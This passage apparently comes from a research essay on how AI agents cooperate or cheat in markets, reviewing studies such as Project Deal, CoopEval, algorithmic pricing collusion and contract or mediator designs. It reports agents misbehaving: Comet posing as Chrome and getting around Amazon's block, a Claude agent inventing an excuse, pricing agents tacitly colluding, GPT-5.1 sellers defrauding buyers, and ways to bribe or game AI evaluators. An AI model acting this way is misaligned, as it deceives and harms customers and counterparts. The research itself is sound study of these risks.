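Google's mandates mainly help with the fourth test of a one-shot encounter, because a signed record of what the customer allowed makes it easier to settle a dispute and reverse the gain from cheating. Visa's signatures help with the second and third, because they let a shop connect one visit with the last. Neither protocol shows whether the agent's earlier customers or sellers were satisfied. An agent that has caused a hundred disputes can still produce a valid signature unless somebody tracks the disputes and revokes its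 key.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the agent in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Amazon alleged that the agent shopped from inside customers' Amazon accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that when Amazon blocked the agent, Perplexity released an update that got around the block. Perplexity argued that an agent working on a customer's instructions has the same rights as the customer and doesn't need to announce itself.

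Amazon knew which customer's account was being used, but it couldn't tell whether a person or a program was clicking, or which company had built the program. It could therefore keep a record of each customer but not of Comet. If Comet repeatedly ordered the wrong item and returned it, the returns would count against the customers. Perplexity's argument is reasonable if the only question is whom to bill, but it is weaker if the software itself can be at fault, because the customer may not know what it did either.

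Perplexity was not unusual. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agent products. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Some of those products may do so without documenting it, and the index predates both Muse and Dots. But a shop that wanted to treat agents according to their past conduct would have had trouble recognising most of them.

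### Bargaining between people who know each other

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best public account of agents negotiating for people on both sides. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. In December 2025, its model Claude interviewed them for up to ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. A separate Claude agent then represented each person in a marketplace on the company's Slack. The agents posted items, made offers and closed deals without asking the people they represented to approve anything.

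The agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The owners then met to hand over the goods.

Anthropic doesn't report how many pairs of people traded more than once, but the number was probably small. If the 186 deals had been spread randomly across the 2,346 possible pairs among 69 people, about 96% of the pairs that traded would have done so only once. The trading records would therefore look even more one-shot than those of eBay in 1999, where the figure was 89%. But the participants all worked for the same company, so a seller who promised a working lamp and brought in a broken one might have had to face the buyer again at work. One participant told Claude that because the market was with coworkers, "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler."

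The agents also could not take the money and keep the goods, since people made the exchange in person. They could still drive a hard bargain or misdescribe an item. At least one agent did make something up. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it apologised for a slow reply and blamed a house move that had not happened. This was harmless, but making up details about a used car for sale would be cheating.

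Project Deal is more informative about who gains from a bargain. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time and used only one for the real exchange. In two of the others, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

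The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

This matters for repeated dealing because customers can punish a seller only for what they notice. A seller whose agent overcharges every customer by $2.68 loses no future business if the customers think the price is fair. List's local dealers were in a similar position before anyone graded tickets. Hard bargaining is not cheating, though, and a buyer who was content to pay $65 for the bicycle still gained from the deal.

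Owners' wishes about how to bargain had little measurable effect on prices. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. The difference was not statistically significant after Anthropic accounted for this. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay detectably less. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, someone who tells an agent to be gentle to protect a relationship can't be sure that the other side will see a difference in the terms.

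Firms began automating talks with suppliers before this experiment. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Remko Van Hoek and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of Pactum's software at Walmart's Canadian business. Walmart has too many small suppliers for its buyers to negotiate with each one, so a chatbot negotiated changes to discounts and payment terms. Of the 89 suppliers in the trial, 64% reached an agreement, against a target of 20%. The talks took 11 days on average, and Walmart saved 1.5% of the spending involved.

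Walmart and these suppliers deal with each other repeatedly. The suppliers already sold to Walmart and wanted to continue, and a signed contract bound both sides. The chatbot negotiated with people, so the case doesn't show how two agents behave with each other. It suggests that firms first hand over to software the negotiations in which a mistake does little harm and the relationship limits what either side will try. If the chatbot pushed a good supplier too hard, Walmart would have to find another.

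### Prices as a repeated game

Pricing software is the clearest case of machines that repeatedly face the same counterparts. The owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road compete every day, see each other's prices and have no plans to move. Each would gain by undercutting the other once, but both would earn more if neither did. For the owners, keeping the price high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Customers are not players in this game, and they pay more when the owners cooperate.

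The threshold is easy to work out for identical products. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of M each round when they all charge the price a monopolist would. One that cuts its price slightly takes the whole M for a round, after which the others drop their prices to cost and nobody earns anything. Keeping the price high brings M/n in every round, or M/(n(1 − δ)) in all, where δ is again the continuation probability. This is at least M when:

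δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Software makes this condition easier to meet because it shortens the rounds. A fuel station that cuts its price gains a week of extra customers if the station across the road takes a week to notice, but almost none if a program matches the cut within minutes.

Competition law in most countries forbids rivals from agreeing on prices, but it is hard to apply when they reach high prices without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. Human managers find tacit collusion hard to achieve among more than a few firms, and until recently it was unclear whether programs could learn it by themselves.

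### Programs that learn to punish a price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms selling similar products, each with a simple learning program that chose among 15 prices. Each program kept a table of how much it estimated each price would earn in the long run, given what both firms had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, less often as time went on, and it updated the table with each result. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices.

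The programs ended up charging well above the competitive price. On a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is a monopolist's profit, their profits were typically between 70% and 90%. The figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, a slower decline than economists would expect from human sellers.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly designed program might fail to discover that a lower price would earn more. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back to their earlier level. In most cases, the program forced to cut its price lost money overall. The programs had learned a milder version of grim trigger, in which the punishment is temporary.

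Later researchers questioned how far these results apply to real markets. Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average in the main example, which would be 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, as Calvano and colleagues suggest, but a program trained against one opponent may not cooperate with another. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that some apparently collusive prices come from programs that stop experimenting too early. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that a program's design also strongly affects prices. Programs that also learned from what every other price would have earned in each round ended up charging close to competitive prices.

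The objection about speed does not apply to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave the pricing task to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each agent saw recent prices, sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself for the next round. Without any training on the task, pairs of agents settled on prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds.

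Both versions of the instructions told the agent to seek long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. Agents charged less when the instructions added that a lower price usually brings more sales, but still more than they would have under competition. In their notes, agents often gave avoiding a price war as a reason for keeping prices up. A firm could therefore give its agent lawful, ordinary instructions and, without foreseeing it, end up with prices that hurt its customers.

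Both agents in each pair ran on the same model, which may have helped them settle on the same approach. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. The market was very simple, with two sellers, stable demand and no new firms attracted by the high profits.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first circulated in 2020 and published in 2024. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority almost at once, so the researchers had a detailed record of prices from 2016 to 2018. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available in Germany in 2017.

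No list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers treated a station as an adopter if its behaviour suddenly changed in several ways at about the same time, for example if it began changing prices more often and responding faster to rivals. Stations that choose new software may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers, so the researchers used decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict which of its stations would adopt.

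In the 2020 version, stations that adopted the software raised their margins by about 9% on average, but only where they had competitors nearby. This is hard to explain by better demand prediction alone, since a station with no local rival would benefit from that too.

In places with exactly two stations, average margins did not change if only one adopted a pricing program. If both did, margins rose by 28%, starting about a year after the second adoption. The delay fits programs that needed time to learn not to undercut each other. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise is a little over 2 cents.

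This is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but weaker evidence that the programs had learned to punish each other. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, offers another explanation. If one seller's program always reacts quickly to a rival's price, the rival knows that a cut won't win many customers and has less reason to make one. Prices can then rise without any strategy of punishment. The German adoption dates were also inferred, and some stations classed as adopters may have changed their behaviour for other reasons.

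Both explanations depend on sellers meeting repeatedly, seeing what the others do and reacting quickly. Persistent identities, reliable records and frequent dealings would help agents that trade with each other stay honest, but would also help competing sellers keep prices high. Designers of agent markets therefore have to decide who can see whose conduct. Buyers benefit from seeing which sellers delivered what they promised, though they may lose when rival sellers can see each other's prices from minute to minute.

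Published prices also help buyers shop around, so the effect of publishing them depends on how many buyers do. Chile's government began posting every petrol station's prices online in 2012. Fernando Luco found that margins rose by roughly a tenth on average, because stations could watch each other more easily, but rose least where drivers searched most. Personal agents that check every price before each purchase could limit such increases in the same way, provided that they work for the buyer and not for whoever pays them a fee.

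## What language-model agents do in one-shot, repeated and rated games

The pricing agents in the last section met the same rival in every round. Other experiments vary whether a language model meets its counterpart again and whether it can see a stranger's past behavior, so they show how much its choices depend on the type of encounter. The broadest is CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, which supplied the payoffs for the shopping agents' swap.

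### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own total points, so the experiment measures how models pursue self-interest and gives little evidence of how generous they would be without that instruction.

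Two of the four games are the prisoner's dilemma and the simplified trust game. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Naming $4 against a rival's $5 earns $6, while matching the rival earns $5. If both sellers keep reasoning this way, they end up at $2. The fourth is a public goods game, in which three players each decide whether to put one unit into a common pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally. A player gets back only half of what it puts in, but all three do better if everyone contributes than if no one does.

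In the simplest set-up, the models played once, with no record of earlier play. In the second, they played repeatedly with the same co-player, with an 80% chance of a further round after each one. Two more set-ups kept the 80% chance but gave each model a new co-player every round and a record of past play. The short record showed what the co-player had done in the last three rounds. The long record also showed what that co-player's earlier partners had done in their own previous rounds, and so on through earlier partners. In the last two set-ups, the models played only once. In one, they could let a mediator choose for them according to a published rule, and in the other, they could sign a contract for payments that depended on what each player did.

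An 80% chance of another round should be enough for cooperation in all four games. The thresholds already worked out for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game are below 80%, and the same formula gives 25% for the traveler's dilemma and 50% for the public goods game.

The table scales average payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

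| Set-up | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played once | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Same co-player | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| New co-players, short record | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| New co-players, long record | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Played once, mediator | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
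| Played once, contract | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

The newer models almost always defected when they played once with no help, whether or not they reasoned first. The exception, GPT-4o from May 2024, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its unit about 80% of the time.

In the trust game, the two players' payoffs add up to 20 whenever the first player invests, even if the second keeps everything. A score of 0.89 therefore means that first players invested about 89% of the time, but it doesn't show how often second players shared.

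Each match-up ran only three times, so the result for any particular pair of models in one game is weak evidence. The averages are more reliable because they rest on more than 50,000 decisions. Fixed partners did better than either kind of record in all four games, so that finding is fairly reliable. The order of the top three set-ups is less certain, because fixed partners beat both mediators and contracts in the trust game.

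Mediators and contracts still produced a good deal of cooperation between players who would never meet again. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the players voted on which to use. One good proposal was often enough for cooperation, and players accepted the winning contract in most cases. Mediators did worse than contracts on average, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator they had helped choose. GPT-4o scored only 0.243 with mediators, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85.

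### Why records did worse than fixed partners

Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players can sustain full cooperation with a fixed partner or with the long record if another round is likely enough. They prove a slightly weaker result for the short record. Universal defection is also an equilibrium in each case, so the models had to reach cooperation without being able to agree on it first.

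With changing partners, models other than Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. Each of these defections stayed visible for three rounds. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a co-player that had defected in the previous round, which added a defection to their own records. An early defection can therefore spread when partners change, much as it does in Ellison's anonymous populations, whereas with a fixed partner it harms only that pair.

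In the set-up with records, models also cooperated less with a co-player that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that models gave for their choices. With records, models cited uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of cases, far more often than in the other set-ups, and hardly ever cited reciprocating cooperation.

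The long record did worse than the short record in all four games, although in theory it should have helped, because it shows whether a player defected against an honest partner or a known cheat. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the results may depend on how easily a model can see what an arrangement changes. A model can read the new payoffs directly in a contract, but with a record it has to work out what a history predicts and how to respond. The long record was a tree of matches within matches, in which the same round could appear several times. Tewolde adds that the models had no way to agree on a common rule for judging the record, such as the standing rule, which excuses players that refuse to cooperate with cheats.

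Difficulty in reading histories is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The same models also played a stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Full cooperation earns 5 points. The models averaged 3.67 when they played once, 4.79 with a fixed partner, and 4.96 and 4.89 with the short and long records. So changing partners and long histories caused problems when a model could gain by cheating and the others had to deter it, but not when the models needed only reassurance that others would cooperate.

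The students in Bolton and colleagues' experiment also traded more with fixed partners (83% of rounds) than with strangers, whether there was feedback (56%) or not (37%). The closest figures for the models are the shares of first players who invested in the trust game, which were 89% with fixed partners, 67% with strangers who had a short record and 9% with strangers who had none. The comparison is rough because the games differ in their payoffs and in who moves first, but it suggests that in a simple buyer-and-seller game the record helped the models at least as much as feedback helped the students. It also suggests that the low average for records comes largely from the other games.

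### Why a shorter future seemed to help

Tewolde and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with different chances of another round. With the short record, the average score fell from 0.54 when the chance was 70% to 0.41 at 80% and 0.32 at 90%. This is surprising, because players have more to lose by cheating when the game is likely to last longer.

Part of the effect may come from the scoring. Each game ran for a fixed number of rounds instead of ending at random, and each round was weighted by the chance of reaching it. With a 70% chance of continuing after each round, the first three rounds carry about two-thirds of the weight, but with a 90% chance they carry about 30%. If cooperation declines as bad records build up, the same behaviour will score higher at 70%.

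The results were also noisy. With the long record, the scores were 0.47, 0.36 and 0.41, so they did not decline steadily. With the short record, Claude's own earnings rose from 1.20 points a round at 70% to 1.54 at 80%, then fell to 1.16 at 90%. With only three runs per setting, these swings may be due to chance.

The finding is therefore weak evidence that a shorter future makes models more cooperative. It better supports the view that they respond little to the length of the future, since scores with a fixed partner showed no clear pattern either (0.86, 0.77 and 0.84). All three chances of another round exceed the threshold of 0.5, so a player that checked only whether cooperation could be worthwhile would have behaved the same way each time. A test with chances on both sides of the threshold would be more informative.

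### When better-scoring models become more common

People may switch to whichever model earns them the most. To see where this would lead, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and calculated how the shares would change over 1,000 steps. At each step, models that earned more than the others gained a larger share. The payoffs came from games already played, so no model learned anything new.

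When models played once with no help, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and the others exploited it until its share dwindled. With fixed partners, the score rose from 0.587 to 0.992. Pairs that kept cooperating earned more than pairs stuck in mutual defection, so models that could sustain cooperation spread. The score reached 1.000 with mediators and 0.999 with contracts.

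This is encouraging for markets with regular partners, because users' selfish choices could increase cooperation. But small differences between models can grow large over 1,000 steps, and three runs per match-up leave those differences uncertain. Users also choose models for other reasons, such as price or the apps they already have.

Tewolde and colleagues could not do the calculation for records because it needs a payoff for each pair of models, and no such payoff exists when a player's partner changes every round. The result therefore leaves out rated strangers, the case most like an open market.

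### Sellers who know more than buyers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied a market in which sellers can cheat buyers and still trade with them. Each buyer is equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only minor problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A cure is worth 10 to the buyer, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6. Four sellers announce a price for each treatment, and four buyers then choose a seller or stay out. All eight agents ran on GPT-5.1.

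With no rules, a selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Buyers who foresee this should still buy if the higher price is no more than 3, because half of them will be cured, for an average gain of 2 per buyer. Theory therefore predicts trade at a low price, with frequent fraud.

In 50 one-shot markets, no buyer went to sellers with no stated objective. These sellers asked an average of 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, and they planned to cheat every time. Their prices were not low enough to make up for the cheating, so a buyer would have lost about 3. When a liability rule forced sellers to cure every buyer, all buyers entered the market, though sellers still overcharged them.

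In a second version, the same eight agents traded for 16 rounds. Competition pushed prices down but did not eliminate fraud. When sellers had instructions to maximise their own earnings, nearly all buyers were entering by the fourth round. The table compares GPT-5.1 sellers that had no stated objective with people who played the same game in an experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

| | People | GPT-5.1 |
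|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded, sellers not recognisable | 73% | 77% |
| Buyers who traded, sellers recognisable | 85% | 88% |
| Serious problems given the cheap treatment, sellers not recognisable | 73% | 99.8% |
| Serious problems given the cheap treatment, sellers recognisable | 64% | 87% |

A buyer who paid and wasn't cured knew that the seller had cheated. When sellers kept the same label throughout, the buyer could have avoided that seller next time. But buyers mostly chose by price, and switching wouldn't have helped much because nearly all the sellers cheated. When the instructions gave no objective, making sellers recognisable raised the group's total earnings over the 16 rounds from $234 to $322. When the instructions told agents to maximise their own earnings, buyers earned a total of $55 with recognisable sellers and $160 without them. They would have earned $102 by staying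 out.

The agents knew that the game would end after 16 rounds. Backward induction from a known last round implies that selfish sellers should cheat throughout, so the fraud doesn't show that GPT-5.1 would also cheat in a relationship with no fixed end. Buyers should worry more that the buying agents kept coming back. Repetition protects a buyer only if the buyer leaves after bad treatment, and returning customers can make a market look healthier than it is.

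Instructions had a much larger effect than repetition or recognition. When the prompt told sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, they gave the cheap treatment for fewer than 5% of serious problems. Sellers told to maximise the two sides' combined payoff were almost as honest, but they charged so little that they lost money. A buyer can't rely on such instructions, because the seller's principal writes them.

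### Records that agents learn to use

CoopEval's models had no chance to improve their strategies, but the agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) could pass strategies on. Twelve agents running on the same model each started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the researchers paired them as donors and recipients. The donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. Before giving, the donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and to whom. It also saw what that earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

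After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. This continued for ten generations of agents, all using the same release of one model.

Over the generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more, those on GPT-4o gave less, and those on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no overall trend. In the best of five runs for each model, the share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o. Claude's agents started out more generous, and the more generous ones were more likely to survive, which suggests that donors were rewarding generosity. But Claude's results varied widely from run to run.

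The models are now old, and each society used only one of them. But the experiment shows that a chain of past dealings, similar to CoopEval's long record, can support cooperation if agents have time to develop a common way of using it. With another model, the same record can fail to support cooperation.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, report much larger gains from reputation. In their system, RepuNet, each agent writes an opinion of its partner after every meeting, with a score from −1 to 1, and a second opinion on how it thinks others see it. Agents can pass on gossip, and they choose whom to keep as a possible partner. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and traded as investors and trustees. Each scenario ran five times.

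| Share cooperating in the last five rounds | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no written reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These results are more compatible with CoopEval than they seem. Without gossip, agents knew about others only from their own meetings with them, yet cooperation hardly fell. The system therefore seems to work mainly by helping agents remember good partners and return to them, which is closer to direct reciprocity than to a record that strangers can read. CoopEval's models could not choose their partners or refuse to play. Ren and colleagues also gave some of their agents a preference for the common good from the start, while CoopEval told every model to maximise its own points.

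Like eBay's ratings, the gossip in the energy scenario was mostly positive (about 90%), and agents talked more about those with good reputations. Such messages can help a newcomer find a good partner but do little to warn anyone about a bad one.

### A reminder about later rounds

An agent may defect in a repeated game because it is thinking only about the current round. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SODE* by adding one sentence to the instructions to remind the model that the best strategy for a single round might not bring the highest total over the whole game. They did not change the rules or payoffs.

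The study used five small open models, of which three were reasoning models and two were ordinary models trained to follow instructions. Each played 30 rounds against programmed opponents, some generous and some designed to exploit cooperation. Jung and colleagues measured how much more often a model cooperated with the generous opponents than with the exploitative ones. For Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, this gap was 53 percentage points without the reminder and 80 with it. With the reminder, it cooperated more steadily with generous opponents and still stopped cooperating with exploitative ones.

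The reminder did not help the instruction-following model it was tested on. Without it, the two instruction-following models cooperated about equally with both sorts of opponent, which left them open to exploitation. Adding the reminder to the prompt could therefore make some agents better long-term partners, but a principal should test it on the model it plans to use. It would not help in an encounter that really is one-shot.

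Jung and colleagues also ran single rounds with strangers, which test the effect of a rating more directly. The model saw the stranger's public score, from −5 to 5, and a short history consistent with it. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-following models 37 points more often. So even small models can act on a reputation when it is given as a clear number. This fits Tewolde's suggestion that CoopEval's histories were too hard to interpret, although the two experiments used different models and instructions.

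In half of these rounds, the instructions said that future opponents would see the model's choice, and in the other half that the choice was anonymous and would leave no record. Visibility raised cooperation by about 12 points among reasoning models and 4 among the others, much less than the effect of what the model could see about its counterpart. A designer who hopes that ratings will make agents behave well is relying on the effect of visibility, which was small here. However, a bad score could not actually lose the model anything in later rounds, so the effect may be larger in a market.

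In anonymous rounds, reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect score than against one with a score of 4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models may have been exploiting the most trustworthy partners when nobody would find out. If so, a high rating could bring an honest agent more customers but also expose it to more cheating.

### Whether simple games predict what deployed agents do

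The Cooperative AI Foundation argued in November 2025 that more prisoner's dilemma experiments are unlikely to help. Its main objection is that toy games with current models give no robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings. The games leave out most of what matters in real deals, and small changes in wording can alter what a model does even when the payoffs stay the same. The famous games also appear in models' training data, and models may behave differently when they detect a test.

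CoopEval supports some of these worries. Its prompts labelled the actions A0 and A1 and never named the games, but in an example that Tewolde and colleagues print, Gemini still identifies the game as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". The models also performed best in that game, which the researchers think may be because it appears often in training data.

The Foundation also warns that a model may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its goal, which could give false reassurance. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes worked out that one action was best whatever the other player did, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". Some of its cooperation in one-shot games was probably a mistake that a more capable successor would not repeat. The newer models in CoopEval hardly ever cooperated in these games, and developers have since released stronger ones.

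Simple games are useful because they isolate causes. In CoopEval, the same models played the same games with the same instructions, and only the arrangement changed. Unless it was due to chance, the rise from 0.072 to 0.587 must therefore come from having a fixed partner and future rounds with that partner. Data from deployed agents can't separate causes this well. An agent that treats its regular suppliers honestly may do so because it expects to deal with them again, or because its principal chose honest suppliers and told it to be fair.

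This defence supports comparisons between mechanisms better than it supports exact scores. It is reasonable to expect that a fixed partner will usually make cooperation easier for similar models. There is much less reason to expect the 58.7% figure to hold in a real market, since the same arrangement scored 0.89 in one game and 0.33 in another. Tewolde describes the ranking of mechanisms as a starting point, because each was tested in only one or two versions, and plans to add deceptive opponents and more realistic markets.

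The Foundation would rather have researchers study separately how each agent property it lists affects interactions between agents. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* extends this to properties that appear only when agents interact. The two approaches can support each other. For instance, Jung and colleagues use a reminder in a prisoner's dilemma to test whether a model considers future rounds.

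Experiments of this kind show what models do in a given type of encounter, but they can't show how common each type is among deployed agents, because the researchers decide who meets whom. CoopEval's 80% chance of another round, for example, is a design choice, not a measurement of any market. A forecast needs both pieces of information. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated 77% of the time with regular partners and 10% of the time with strangers who had no record. If deployed agents behaved the same way, they would cooperate in about 23% of all encounters if a fifth were with regular partners, and in about 64% if four-fifths were.

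## Mechanisms that work without a second meeting

In CoopEval, models that played only once with contracts or mediators cooperated more on average than models in repeated play with a fixed partner. Contracts and mediators change what an agent can gain by defecting within the encounter, so they need neither future meetings nor a record of past behavior. Agents can also base their choice on the other agent's code, or on how similarly the two make decisions. Each of these designs can get two strangers to complete the shopping agents' swap, but each requires the market to provide something different.

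### Contracts and deposits

Suppose the two agents sign a contract before they swap. If only one hands over its holding, the one that kept its holding must pay 2 to the other. Otherwise, neither pays.

| | Second agent hands over | Second agent holds on |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent hands over** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **First agent holds on** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A lone defector still collects 3 but pays 2, which leaves it with 1. The agent it tried to cheat gets 2 instead of nothing. An agent now earns 2 by handing over and 1 by holding on, whatever its counterpart does. Any payment above 1 would be enough to deter defection, because an agent otherwise gains 1 by defecting.

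A contract takes effect only if both sides accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that players' separate promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In CoopEval's set-up, it is also an equilibrium for both agents to reject every contract and then defect, since neither can put a contract into force alone.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves that if agents have a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats gives the group its highest total payoff. But the total may be split unevenly. In CoopEval, where a score of 1 is what a player earns if everyone cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts, and Claude scored 0.557. A score above 1 has to come at other players' expense, so an agent that signs contracts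 too generously can lose money in a market where nearly everyone cooperates.

The payment also has to be reliable. If cheats pay only half the time, a promised payment of 2 costs a cheat 1 on average, which cancels the gain from cheating but deters nobody. A deposit solves this because each agent gives the money to a third party before the swap and gets it back only if it delivers.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of one agent hiring another for a computing job. The hiring agent pays into a smart contract, the other agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money.

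An escrow service could also hold both sides of the swap and exchange them only once both have arrived. If only one agent hands over its holding, the service returns it, so each side gets a payoff of 1 unless the swap is completed. An agent can no longer lose anything by handing over, and nobody has to set a penalty. This works for money or files, but a third party can't give back an hour of computing time that someone has already used.

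### Deciding whether the work was done

A smart contract can check a payment or a mathematical proof, but not whether a market report is good. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that an AI judge could read the work and the terms and return a verdict, which the contract would carry out.

The judge's mistakes change how large the penalty has to be. Say the judge penalises a cheat with probability q and an honest agent with probability e, and the penalty is t. Against an honest counterpart, cheating earns 3 − qt and honesty earns 2 − et, so honesty pays when:

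(q − e) × t > 1

The penalty must be above 1.25 if the judge is right 90% of the time in both cases, and above 5 if the judge is right 60% of the time. At 60%, an honest agent would be risking 5 on a swap that gains it 1, so many would reasonably refuse to sign.

A judge can also be dishonest. A cheat that the judge clears keeps 3, which is 1 more than it would get by being honest, so it still gains after paying any bribe below 1. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, lists four attacks on the evaluators that some escrow systems use. An attacker could bribe an evaluator, register many evaluators to raise the odds that the system picks one of them, run both the seller and the evaluator, or insert its own evaluator into a deal just before the blockchain records the assignment.

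Still, the problem is easier to manage in this form. An evaluator that handles thousands of deals has future business to lose, even if the buyers and sellers never meet again. Buyers also need to watch only a few long-lived evaluators rather than a very large number of strangers, as long as the market doesn't let evaluators change their names freely.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a design that avoids relying on judgement where possible. The client and provider sign a contract in a formal language, and a program run by a third party they both trust carries out each of the agent's actions only after checking a proof. The client can't withhold a payment the provider has earned, and the provider can't collect without showing that the work is complete. The guarantee also covers malicious agents, because the program checks the actions an agent requests, not its reasoning. The design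 suits payments, bookings and access to documents, where both sides can define "complete" in advance. So far, it covers only one agent under one contract.

When no one can write the terms that precisely, people have to settle disputes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts for high-value deals name an arbitrator, a standard of evidence and a cancellation period, but warns that this works only at human speed.

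### Mediators

A mediator acts for the agents that delegate to it and doesn't fine anyone. For the swap, it could publish a rule that it will hand over for both agents if both delegate, and hold on for an agent that delegates alone. The table gives the first agent's payoff.

| First agent | Second agent delegates | Second agent hands over itself | Second agent holds on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
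| **Hands over itself** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Holds on itself** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

An agent always does better by delegating to the mediator than by handing over directly. It never does worse than by holding on, and it does better if the other agent also delegates. Delegating is therefore safe even if nobody else uses the mediator.

A fee can remove the incentive to delegate. If every agent that delegates pays f, delegating is better than holding on only if the chance that the counterpart also delegates is above f. In a new market where few agents have heard of the mediator, that chance may be too low for agents to start using it. Charging only for completed swaps avoids the problem.

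The rule also penalizes an honest agent that hands over its holding without delegating, because the mediator keeps that holding for its own client. A gentler mediator could cancel the swap and return everything, leaving both sides with 1. Delegating would still be the best reply to a counterpart that delegates. But against an honest agent that doesn't delegate, a client would get 1 by delegating and 3 by cheating directly, so delegating would no longer be the safe choice in every case.

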